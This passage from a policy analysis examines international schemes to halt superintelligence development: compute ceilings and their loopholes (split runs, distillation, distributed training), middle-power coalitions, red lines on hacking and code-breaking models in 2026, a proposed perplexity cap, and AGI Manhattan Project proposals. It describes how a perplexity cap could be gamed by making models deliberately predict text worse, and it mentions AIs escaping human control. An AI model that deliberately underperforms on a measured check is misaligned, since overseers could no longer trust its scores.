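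The wider trend supports this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup roughly coincided with the new emphasis on reinforcement learning. But developers also began letting models do much more computing before they answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the effects of these changes are hard to separate because they arrived within a few months of each other.

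MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so a developer couldn't avoid the ceiling by shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models is a weaker safeguard. It allows a developer to run 1,000 chips for about three days to improve a model that may have taken a hundred or a thousand times as much compute to create. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much more capable a leading model could become within that limit.

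A developer could also split training into several runs, because the draft limits each run and has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of just under 10^23 come to almost 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each of these and could refuse the later ones, but they wouldn't see runs below 10^22. On the draft's assumptions, sixteen undeclared chips could do one run of just under 10^22 a week, and 100 in about two years, which also comes to almost 10^24. A limit on the total compute used to train a model, across all runs, would close this gap, but inspectors would then need a trustworthy history of every model.

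Another route is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of a stronger one. The new model can gain some of the stronger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The draft's definition of training doesn't clearly include the operations used to generate that output. Inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 operations and could ask where it came from.

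### Running models and spreading out training

Scher and colleagues focused on training because they thought that the AIs of August 2025 weren't capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. They wrote that if developers had already trained an AI that was capable enough, such as one that could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive inspections.

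That condition looks much closer to being met than when they wrote. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. A company could stop all large training runs and still have its existing models search for better algorithms, write training data and test ideas in small experiments. No single run in this work would approach 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling would prevent the company from applying what it learned to a larger model, but the company would be closer to a breakthrough if it later left the agreement or cheated.

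Someone could also spread a training run over many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips, or 1,008 chips in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if the distance between sites didn't slow training. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $32 million, a trivial sum for a large state. The draft counts chips networked to work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so a country would have to declare them. But undeclared chips would be hard to find, because each site would look like an ordinary university laboratory.

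In practice, training a model on scattered chips is inefficient for now. Chips that are training a model have to exchange far more data than chips that are running one, and an ordinary internet connection would slow them down. Scher and colleagues want to keep scattered training inefficient by banning research on how to improve it.

### Lower thresholds and research bans

Scher and colleagues expected their compute thresholds to need changing. The Coalition Technical Body would test the models that developers trained in the supervised band, and if newer models were more capable for the same compute, it could propose a lower ceiling. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless it was approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

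If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7×10^23 after one year and 2.8×10^22 after two to exclude the same abilities. After about two years and seven months, it would reach 10^22, the level below which nobody needs permission. Each cut would forbid projects that had been legal the year before, and a country with unusually efficient algorithms would have a strong reason to veto it.

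The cluster limit would have to shrink too. Even at the older rate of threefold a year, it would fall from 16 chips to less than one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues reject as wrong and perhaps impossible.

MIRI concludes that no ceiling on training compute can hold for long unless governments also restrict research. The draft covers research that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs, as well as research on distributed training, better AI chips and chip manufacturing. The technical staff would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

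Part of their reason is that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A government could lower the ceiling on schedule if the compute needed fell steadily, but another jump like this might come without warning.

A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. To enforce it, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organizations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They concede that a few people with common hardware might pursue an entirely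 different approach to AI unnoticed.

Counting people made more sense in 2025 than it does now. If Chan and colleagues are right that one company could run millions of AIs as researchers, inspectors could interview all 5,000 people and still miss most of the research. They would have to examine what the AIs were doing, and that same problem makes automated research difficult to use as a trigger. A compute ceiling was supposed to avoid the problem and might do so for a year or two, but after that it depends on a ban that someone has to enforce inside the laboratories.

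An additional limit on the compute that companies spend on research might help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips for experiments. Allowing for those chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from about 80% to less than half. In one model he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

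(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If inspectors held a company to a tenth of its current research compute, and its research labor stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35% of its present pace. The limit on training compute would then lose its effect more slowly, and no one would have to judge which ideas were forbidden. But if the company also increased its research labor tenfold by using more capable AIs, progress would be about 26% faster than before the cut.

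## Plans for a coalition of middle powers or an international body

MIRI's draft agreement can't begin without the United States and China, and either could veto a finding against itself. Alex Amadori and co-authors instead propose that middle powers form a coalition to deter everyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes, "middle power" has no settled definition. Here it means a country, such as France or Japan, that has some influence but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence.

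### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier work by the same authors, predicts that an uncontrolled race between superpowers would end with one country gaining a decisive advantage over all the others, humans losing control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind attacking the leader and starting a major war.

A middle power acting alone could do little about any of these. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the machines that make them, but Amadori and co-authors expect that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. A few middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear red line around AI would be vague and they couldn't enforce it in small steps, so rivals might well not believe it.

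The remaining option is to side with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war along the way. If each of these conditions independently had a 60% chance of being met, the strategy would succeed about 22% of the time. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse against anything the superpower later did, including on the middle power's own territory.

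Others think a middle power can get better terms. Forethought, a research group, advises countries such as Britain and Japan to exploit the United States' need for their help to beat China. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it traded capital and energy for access to American AI. But the United States can easily withdraw access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. It would be even harder to enforce a promise meant to hold after one side has superintelligence.

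### From trade restrictions to self-defense

The coalition's plan would prohibit the development of superintelligence and penalize dangerous AI research outside a "verification framework", a system of limits and inspections such as the one in MIRI's draft. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the framework and refuse to import their AI services. If one of these countries moved on to more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

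The agreement would specify in advance the countermeasure for each breach, and all members would respond together. An outsider could then see what penalty its next step would bring, and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. Graduated penalties are also a sensible answer to salami tactics, in which a rival advances by small steps, because members can credibly threaten a small penalty for a small step when nobody would believe the threat of a large one.

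The lowest penalties on the scale are the easiest to apply, because anyone can check whether a country has joined the framework. The higher penalties depend on how dangerous the country's research is. A superpower that refused to join would have no foreign inspectors in its laboratories, so the coalition would have to consider its most severe responses with less evidence than it has for the milder ones.

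The plan's next step after economic isolation is force. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The coalition would therefore declare that "egregiously dangerous" AI research poses an imminent threat tantamount to an armed attack. In extreme cases, members could then claim a right to defend themselves and present preventive action as preemption.

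The argument for this is that whoever automates the main bottlenecks of AI research gains a lead that can only grow, so by the time there was a recognizable attack, nobody could resist it. This argument has some force if its premise is true. But the lead might not keep growing if automated research slows down, and a slowdown is consistent with the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. A superpower would also have no reason to accept a definition of armed attack that a coalition had adopted without it.

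The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show that they were willing to take part while giving up little and without antagonizing a superpower. Rich countries would find the population requirement harder to meet. The European Union has roughly 18% of world GDP at market exchange rates but less than 6% of the population. Adding India would take it past both thresholds, but adding Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan instead would still leave it a little short on population.

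Amadori and co-authors hope that trade restrictions would draw in more countries as the coalition grew, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. They concede that this depends on starting early. Leaders who believed superintelligence was within reach might accept very large temporary costs for a chance at total victory, and even complete economic isolation might not stop them.

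### Pressing members one by one

A commenter on the plan objected that the United States could press members individually and make early defection attractive, instead of confronting the whole coalition. Amadori called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might also discourage countries from joining.

Amadori's main answer was that members would need to be deeply convinced that superintelligence endangers them. Washington would struggle to tempt leaders who thought that, even in the best case, a dominant United States would dismantle their state. That may be right, but the coalition would then depend on beliefs that few governments have shown, much as MAIM depends on leaders who already take sabotage seriously.

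The thresholds make defection more tempting. In a coalition of the European Union and India, for example, Washington would have to win over only India. The United States has already begun to tie likely members to itself. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* describes Pax Silica, a framework that makes access to AI infrastructure conditional on political alignment. The United States signed it in December 2025 with eight other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and India joined in February 2026. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries build with American technology, as Brookings points out, so a middle power may not fully control its own supply-chain bottleneck.

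The policy writer Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the plan is honest about what it would take to influence American AI development from abroad, but he treats that account as evidence against trying. He sees the plan as an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps" and great rewards for defection, and he expects the proposal itself to offend both the United States and the middle powers it asks to make sacrifices. Yet he also thinks that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development if the next few years went badly enough for them, even though it would be economically suicidal. If so, rivals would be better off knowing beforehand what would provoke these countries.

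### Thresholds that an international body adjusts

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that extends MAIM, would move most of the computing power for advanced AI into a few facilities under an international organization. No one could do AI research above a certain compute threshold outside these facilities. As algorithms improved, the organization would lower the threshold and supervise more research.

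Several parties could decide that someone had crossed a red line. The organization could cut a violator off from the most advanced models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power, with harsher measures needing more votes. Separately, a minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing facilities remotely. The threshold is low so that a group of states couldn't protect a dangerous project by outvoting everyone else. As a last resort, any state with the means could use force against a facility on its own judgment. This option is meant for cases where the state's rivals have captured the organization or a country has seized the chips on its territory.

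All this assumes that the United States and China have handed over most of their computing power. To bring that about, the author wants France, Britain or other European states to announce deliberately ambiguous thresholds for intervention. Examples include AIs doing a substantial share of AI research outside a cooperative framework, too little transparency about how a country uses its computing power, and a lead that is becoming dangerously hard to reverse. Until then, each government would decide for itself whether a rival had gone too far.

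The two plans disagree about how clearly to state penalties in advance. Amadori and co-authors want predictable penalties so that outsiders know which thresholds to avoid. The Multi-Sovereign paper favors ambiguity because a government that promised an automatic response might feel forced to escalate to protect its credibility. That worry is reasonable for a threat of force, but a threshold at "substantial" automation invites salami tactics, in which a rival advances in steps too small to clearly cross it.

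The author is confident that France would notice the start of an intelligence explosion, because French engineers work in the leading laboratories. Those engineers might well notice AIs doing more of the work, but measuring the resulting speedup is harder, as METR found at Anthropic. An engineer who reported confidential research to a foreign government would also be taking a serious risk. The author is still unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

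### National bans with international oversight

*A Narrow Path*, from the nonprofit ControlAI, looks more like conventional arms control. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would ban AIs that substantially improve other AIs, AIs that can reliably escape human control, and agents that pursue open-ended goals of their own.

National authorities would enforce these bans at home, while an international agency would audit laboratories and certify that countries were complying. If a country failed to comply, other states, and possibly the UN, would respond. The agency could therefore find a clear breach and no response might follow, as when Russia vetoed Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons.

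A ban on AIs that substantially improve other AIs would also require compellence, because companies already use AIs to do this. The plan leaves developing a proper science of measuring intelligence to its final phase, although inspectors would want one as soon as the bans began.

Miotti (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, has since offered a looser version in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and build an international agreement with other countries. Members could respond to an outsider's project with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He doesn't say which acts would trigger which response, or who would decide whether a project was aimed at superintelligence.

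### Two appeals without a threat

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on which AI systems and uses to ban everywhere. It called for strong enforcement but left governments to decide what form enforcement would take. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the statement's demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable.

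Neither appeal commits any state to respond to a breach. The Statement specifies when the ban should end, but it doesn't assign anyone to certify the consensus or declare a breach. Miotti quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". Taken literally, that description would put OpenAI over the line.

The lack of detail helped the Statement gather support. Its signers included Susan Rice, a Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. They would have found it harder to agree on a FLOP ceiling or on when to use force. Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that rivals would keep developing it anyway, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's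 roadmap to superintelligence and its investments of more than $53 billion.

Leicht doubts that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have even heard of the red lines call, and sees no way the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Supporters reply that the wording will be ready when politicians start to care. Having the wording ready could save time in negotiations, but it doesn't deter a rival deciding today whether to proceed.

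### How many states should have to agree

A group of states can make a red line clearer by agreeing on one text and one set of penalties, but it isn't necessarily better at detecting violations. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a biological weapons program that employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence agencies underestimated the program's size about tenfold until defectors revealed its true scale.

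A group's speed depends largely on how many members have to agree before it acts. Suppose ten states each judge independently whether a rival has crossed a line. Each has a 60% chance of recognizing a real breach and a 10% chance of seeing one that isn't there.

| States needed to trigger a response | Chance of responding to a real breach | Chance of responding to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Over 99.9% | 65% |
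| Three | 99% | 7% |
| Six | 63% | About 0.01% |
| All ten | 0.6% | Almost none |

Requiring three of the ten states to agree works well here, which favors something like the 30% rule. But real governments share intelligence and copy one another's mistakes, as several did over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war. If all ten relied on the same faulty report, requiring more votes would give little protection against a false alarm. Governments that recognized a breach might also keep quiet to avoid a quarrel with a superpower.

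The number of members that should have to agree also depends on the response. Letting a minority order a shutdown is tolerable because members can reverse a mistaken one by switching the computers back on. An attack should require wider agreement, since it can't be undone and a false alarm could start a war. Yet both the middle-power plan and the Multi-Sovereign strategy would let a single state use force, while requiring members to act together on milder measures. This is meant as a backstop in case the group is too slow or too divided. The drawback is that a superpower would have to satisfy the most nervous government able to attack it, whatever the agreed text said.

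## The hacking and code-breaking models of 2026

Two events in 2026 give some idea of how a capability trigger, which depends on what an AI can do, would work in practice. In April, Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at hacking. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure.

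### The abilities that strategists singled out

Sophisticated hacking is one of the three "critical capabilities" in the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*, along with virology and automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred these to AGI because AI's abilities develop unevenly, so they expected no single moment at which AI would become generally intelligent. In 2024, for example, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". People can at least test for a specific ability.

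*Superintelligence Strategy* raised two separate worries about hacking ability. Terrorists might get hold of it, which calls for keeping the models out of their hands. A state might also build a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure. The paper called this advantage "subnuclear dominance", because the victim would still have its nuclear deterrent. A strategic monopoly would remove that deterrent too. A government could draw its red line at either advantage, or much earlier, at a model that merely hacks very well.

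Barnett and Scher's example of a red line, training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability, is one of the early ones. They also wrote that threats to enforce red lines can work only if security at AI projects is strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

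Everyone else had to judge the leap from published evidence. Epoch AI reviewed that evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

Both findings pose problems for a red line. A foreign analyst extending the trend would have expected this skill in about November and been unprepared for it in April. Anthropic would probably have crossed a rival's red line at "advanced cyber ability" if the term meant exploiting flaws, but not clearly if it meant finding them.

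On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A foreign government that tested the public version would have been partly testing those safeguards.

In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private fears in China about Mythos, a closed American model that China could not use. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, expressed similar fears publicly. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find flaws in large numbers, link them into attack paths automatically and complete complex hacking tasks, which put China's critical infrastructure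 at serious risk. He didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China.

This is the clearest case so far of a rival government objecting to what particular American models can do. Chen's description could serve as a draft red line, but he didn't present it as one. It covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them, so it includes the skill for which the evidence about Mythos was weakest.

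China's own position complicates the complaint. Days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students in China can do this with an American company's product, it is hard to define a red line against one country having the ability.

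The feared attacks had not arrived either. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could reshape cyber operations within months. By mid-September, as Martin noted, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion. Defenders may have been getting more out of the new models than attackers were, or attackers may have been saving the flaws they had found, and outsiders would have had trouble telling which.

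### A week of warnings about cryptography

The December announcement followed a confusing week. On November 30, Anthropic published research in which an unreleased model found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The company had already shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's security.

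On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) described two statements from that day that were hard to reconcile. The NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. It wasn't clear whether the agencies were referring to Monday's research or something else.

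On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Monday's research. He added that Britain had heard of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms.

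The companies confirmed on Saturday that they had made the discoveries separately. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new standards. The companies are keeping their methods and exact dates of discovery secret.

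The statement includes no forecast that the models would be able to do this. The companies say they test for cryptographic ability before release to learn what a model can do, which suggests they didn't know beforehand. The order in which others found out is clearer. Washington learned first, then at least one close ally in secret, and then the public, including China.

Other governments focused on their own defenses. According to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), the British prime minister's office agreed that the advances could pose a serious risk to encryption but said the risk was neither imminent nor widespread. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for its most important systems. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*, reported that the European Commission shared the NSA's concerns and also kept its 2030 target for critical infrastructure. Claessens (2026),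 in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, reported that German authorities had not ruled out earlier deadlines.

### If China had drawn a line at code-breaking

Suppose that in 2025 China had threatened to act against any American AI project whose models could break widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had no reliable way to comply except to stop making their models better at mathematics. They were training general models, and the American agencies attributed the danger to "problem-solving capabilities".

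China would then have had to decide when someone had crossed the red line. Monday's attack was theoretical and concerned the wrong systems. Wednesday's warning gave no details, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. There were also rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. A government that acted on those rumors could have started a conflict over a result that didn't exist.

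Even Saturday's confirmation leaves out what a rival would most need to know, which is whether the weakness is trivial, disastrous or somewhere in between. Breaking a code that takes 2^128 steps is far beyond all the computers in the world. A method a thousand times faster would still need about 2^118 steps, which is also hopeless, but one that needed only 2^60 would be within easy reach of a government. The statements "we found a weakness", "the weakness is valid" and "there is no immediate threat" could all be true of many methods between those two.

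A more precise line would have worked better only if its drafters had guessed the right ability. A line against exploiting software flaws would probably have covered Mythos but not the cryptographic discoveries, which concern mathematics rather than faulty programs. A line against mathematical code-breaking would have done the reverse. A line against the ability to destroy a country's infrastructure would have covered neither, on the public evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues listed hacking as a critical capability in 2025, but it is unclear whether their list includes new mathematics.

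Testing could settle some of this if rivals agreed on a test. But the test could saturate, as Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability did. If one model scores 97% and the next 99%, the scores don't show whether the second is slightly or vastly better.

A passing result also goes out of date, since a model's abilities keep growing after its main training. An inspector could certify in March that a model was below the line, and engineers could improve it past the line by August. The rival would need to keep testing every important model, including versions the company uses only internally.

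Defensive and offensive work are especially hard to separate here because both begin with the same discovery. The companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for testing, but the Chinese government would see it differently. The NSA, which helped organize the defense, protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it is also the agency best placed to exploit the weakness.

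The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and China presumably worries that the NSA is doing the same. Switching to new encryption standards protects future messages but not those a spy agency has already recorded.

Still, the switch to post-quantum encryption makes code-breaking a doubtful reason for sabotage. Whitehouse said that this encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. A state that fears code-breaking can switch its own systems too, at far less risk than attacking a foreign laboratory. A capability line makes more sense for an ability that a state can't defend against in time. Whether a state can defend itself in time depends on its preparations as much as on the AI, and a developer abroad can't easily judge those preparations.

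Some evidence of offensive preparation is less ambiguous than a model's abilities. Leaked documents published earlier in 2026 appeared to show a platform, backed by the Chinese state, for rehearsing cyberattacks on replicas of neighboring countries' infrastructure and possibly for training AI to help. Such replicas have no obvious defensive purpose, but the outside world learned of the platform only through the leak.

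### OpenAI's proposed cap

On the day Anthropic published its lattice research, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. These limits would not require anyone to list dangerous abilities in advance. They would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

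To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice the units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) For *N* words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

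Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can forecast it fairly well from smaller training runs, so a company could know before a large run whether the model was likely to pass the limit. Nobody can yet forecast hacking ability this way. An inspector with access to the model could also measure perplexity quickly.

Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a cap, companies would want their models to predict text badly, and it is much easier to make a model worse at something than better. The scores would also depend on which passages were used, since a model trained mostly on mathematics and computer code might do poorly on newspaper articles.

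Kaplan also expected a cap to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Successive versions of Claude Sonnet suggest that this training can improve a model without making it better at predicting text. Companies could then still develop hacking and code-breaking abilities through training that the cap didn't measure.

Language models also overtook people at predicting text years ago, when they were still poor at most jobs, so a given gap in perplexity between a model and humans doesn't correspond to any obvious gap in power. Perplexity might be useful as one of several signs that a company should stop and test its model more thoroughly, but it would be very weak grounds for a rival to threaten sabotage, because it has no settled connection to any danger.

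### Lines on what happens after a discovery

No government had warned its rivals that it would respond to a hacking or code-breaking model, so these events can't show whether such a threat would have deterred anyone. A defender of capability lines could add that a declared line would have given the companies a reason to look for dangerous abilities earlier and to agree with foreign governments on tests.

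That is possible, but a declaration would not have solved the main problem. A threat can influence only what people choose to do, and the companies learned what their models could do by testing them. The threat might also have discouraged testing, because a company that expected sabotage if its model could break codes would be safer not testing for that ability, or not disclosing the result. Since the discoveries, the companies have tightened security around their most capable models. This is sensible protection against theft, but it also makes it harder for rivals to observe their work, and Barnett and Scher considered such visibility a condition for stable threats of sabotage.

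Capability lines look more workable if they govern what a company or state does after it finds a dangerous ability. The United States and China could each promise to restrict access to such a model, to tell the other within 30 days if it finds a weakness in cryptography both countries use, and not to exploit the weakness in the meantime. The red line would be concealing or using the ability, which people can choose not to do. China's foreign ministry has at least called for new international rules on AI's cybersecurity risks under the United Nations, in a spokesperson's November remarks reported in Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

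Such a promise would have drawbacks. Even a notice without technical details would reveal that a weakness existed, and the other side could use its own models to search for it. Each government would also be tempted to delay the notice while its spies exploited the weakness. The other side could detect the delay only if it knew when the discovery was made, and Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the dates, among other facts.

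## The proposed American Manhattan Project for AGI

A government that can't measure what a rival's models can do might judge the rival by what it is trying to build. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) was unusually blunt about such an aim, urging Congress to fund a program "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

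### What the Commission proposed

The proposal is the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defense orders. Suppliers must fill orders with this rating before others.

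The Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The tasks clause comes close to describing superintelligence, although the rest of the definition requires only equality with humans. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the Commission had proposed a Manhattan Project "to build superintelligence", which changes the Commission's term but stays close to the goal it described.

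*Superintelligence Strategy* also adds details to the proposal. It describes the government sending chips to a desert compound full of top researchers, with the declared goal of a strategic monopoly. The Commission's recommendation has no compound, and its stated goal is "U.S. AGI leadership". A Chinese official who read only *Superintelligence Strategy* would think the Commission had proposed something considerably more threatening than it had.

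Congress has not created the program, and the Commission has turned to other subjects. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a recommendation to create an agency for export controls and sanctions. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the Commission also called for a large quantum program that year. The technology chapters of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its attempt to control the AI supply chain. Commissioner Mike Kuiken discussed the AGI project with Axios (2025), but by August 2026 he was calling a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which cited Reuters.

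If Beijing had announced in 2024 that it would act against any American bid for AGI, it would have had to decide whether the Commission's 12 advisers, who control no budget, spoke for the United States. Denis Simon, an analyst quoted by Guancha, thinks China sees the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, which suggests that Beijing might have taken its recommendation seriously. Nobody formally withdrew the recommendation, so Beijing would also have had trouble saying when the offense had ended.

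### The Genesis Mission

A year after the Commission's report, President Donald Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, but for a project with a different purpose. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order in the Federal Register, he described a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He put the Department of Energy in charge.

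The order directs the department to combine federal supercomputers, cloud computing and scientific data. Researchers will use them to train models for science and to build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The priority fields include fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Officials also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo program, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

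So far it looks more like a large research grant program than a Manhattan Project. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the original Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $120 billion, around 24 times the $5 billion figure.

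The Chinese publication Huxiu called Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI era in its headline, but its article explained that the aim was not to train a bigger chatbot. A more suspicious reader could still find reasons for concern in the order. The Department of Energy, which runs Genesis, also runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Classification rules apply, and outside researchers have to pass vetting. Trump hoped for a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and agents that automate semiconductor research could help with that.

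### Whether China has an equivalent

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI" (via ThePrint). But Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool.

The Chinese state supports its AI companies. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that state policy and capital back China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But this support falls well short of a single national project to build AGI. A government seeking a monopoly on advanced AI would be unlikely to encourage companies to give their models away unless it was holding back better ones.

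The committee treats the giveaway as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. If both governments used intent as a trigger, Washington could therefore interpret Chinese openness as hostile, and Beijing could interpret American secrecy the same way.

### A visible bid for monopoly

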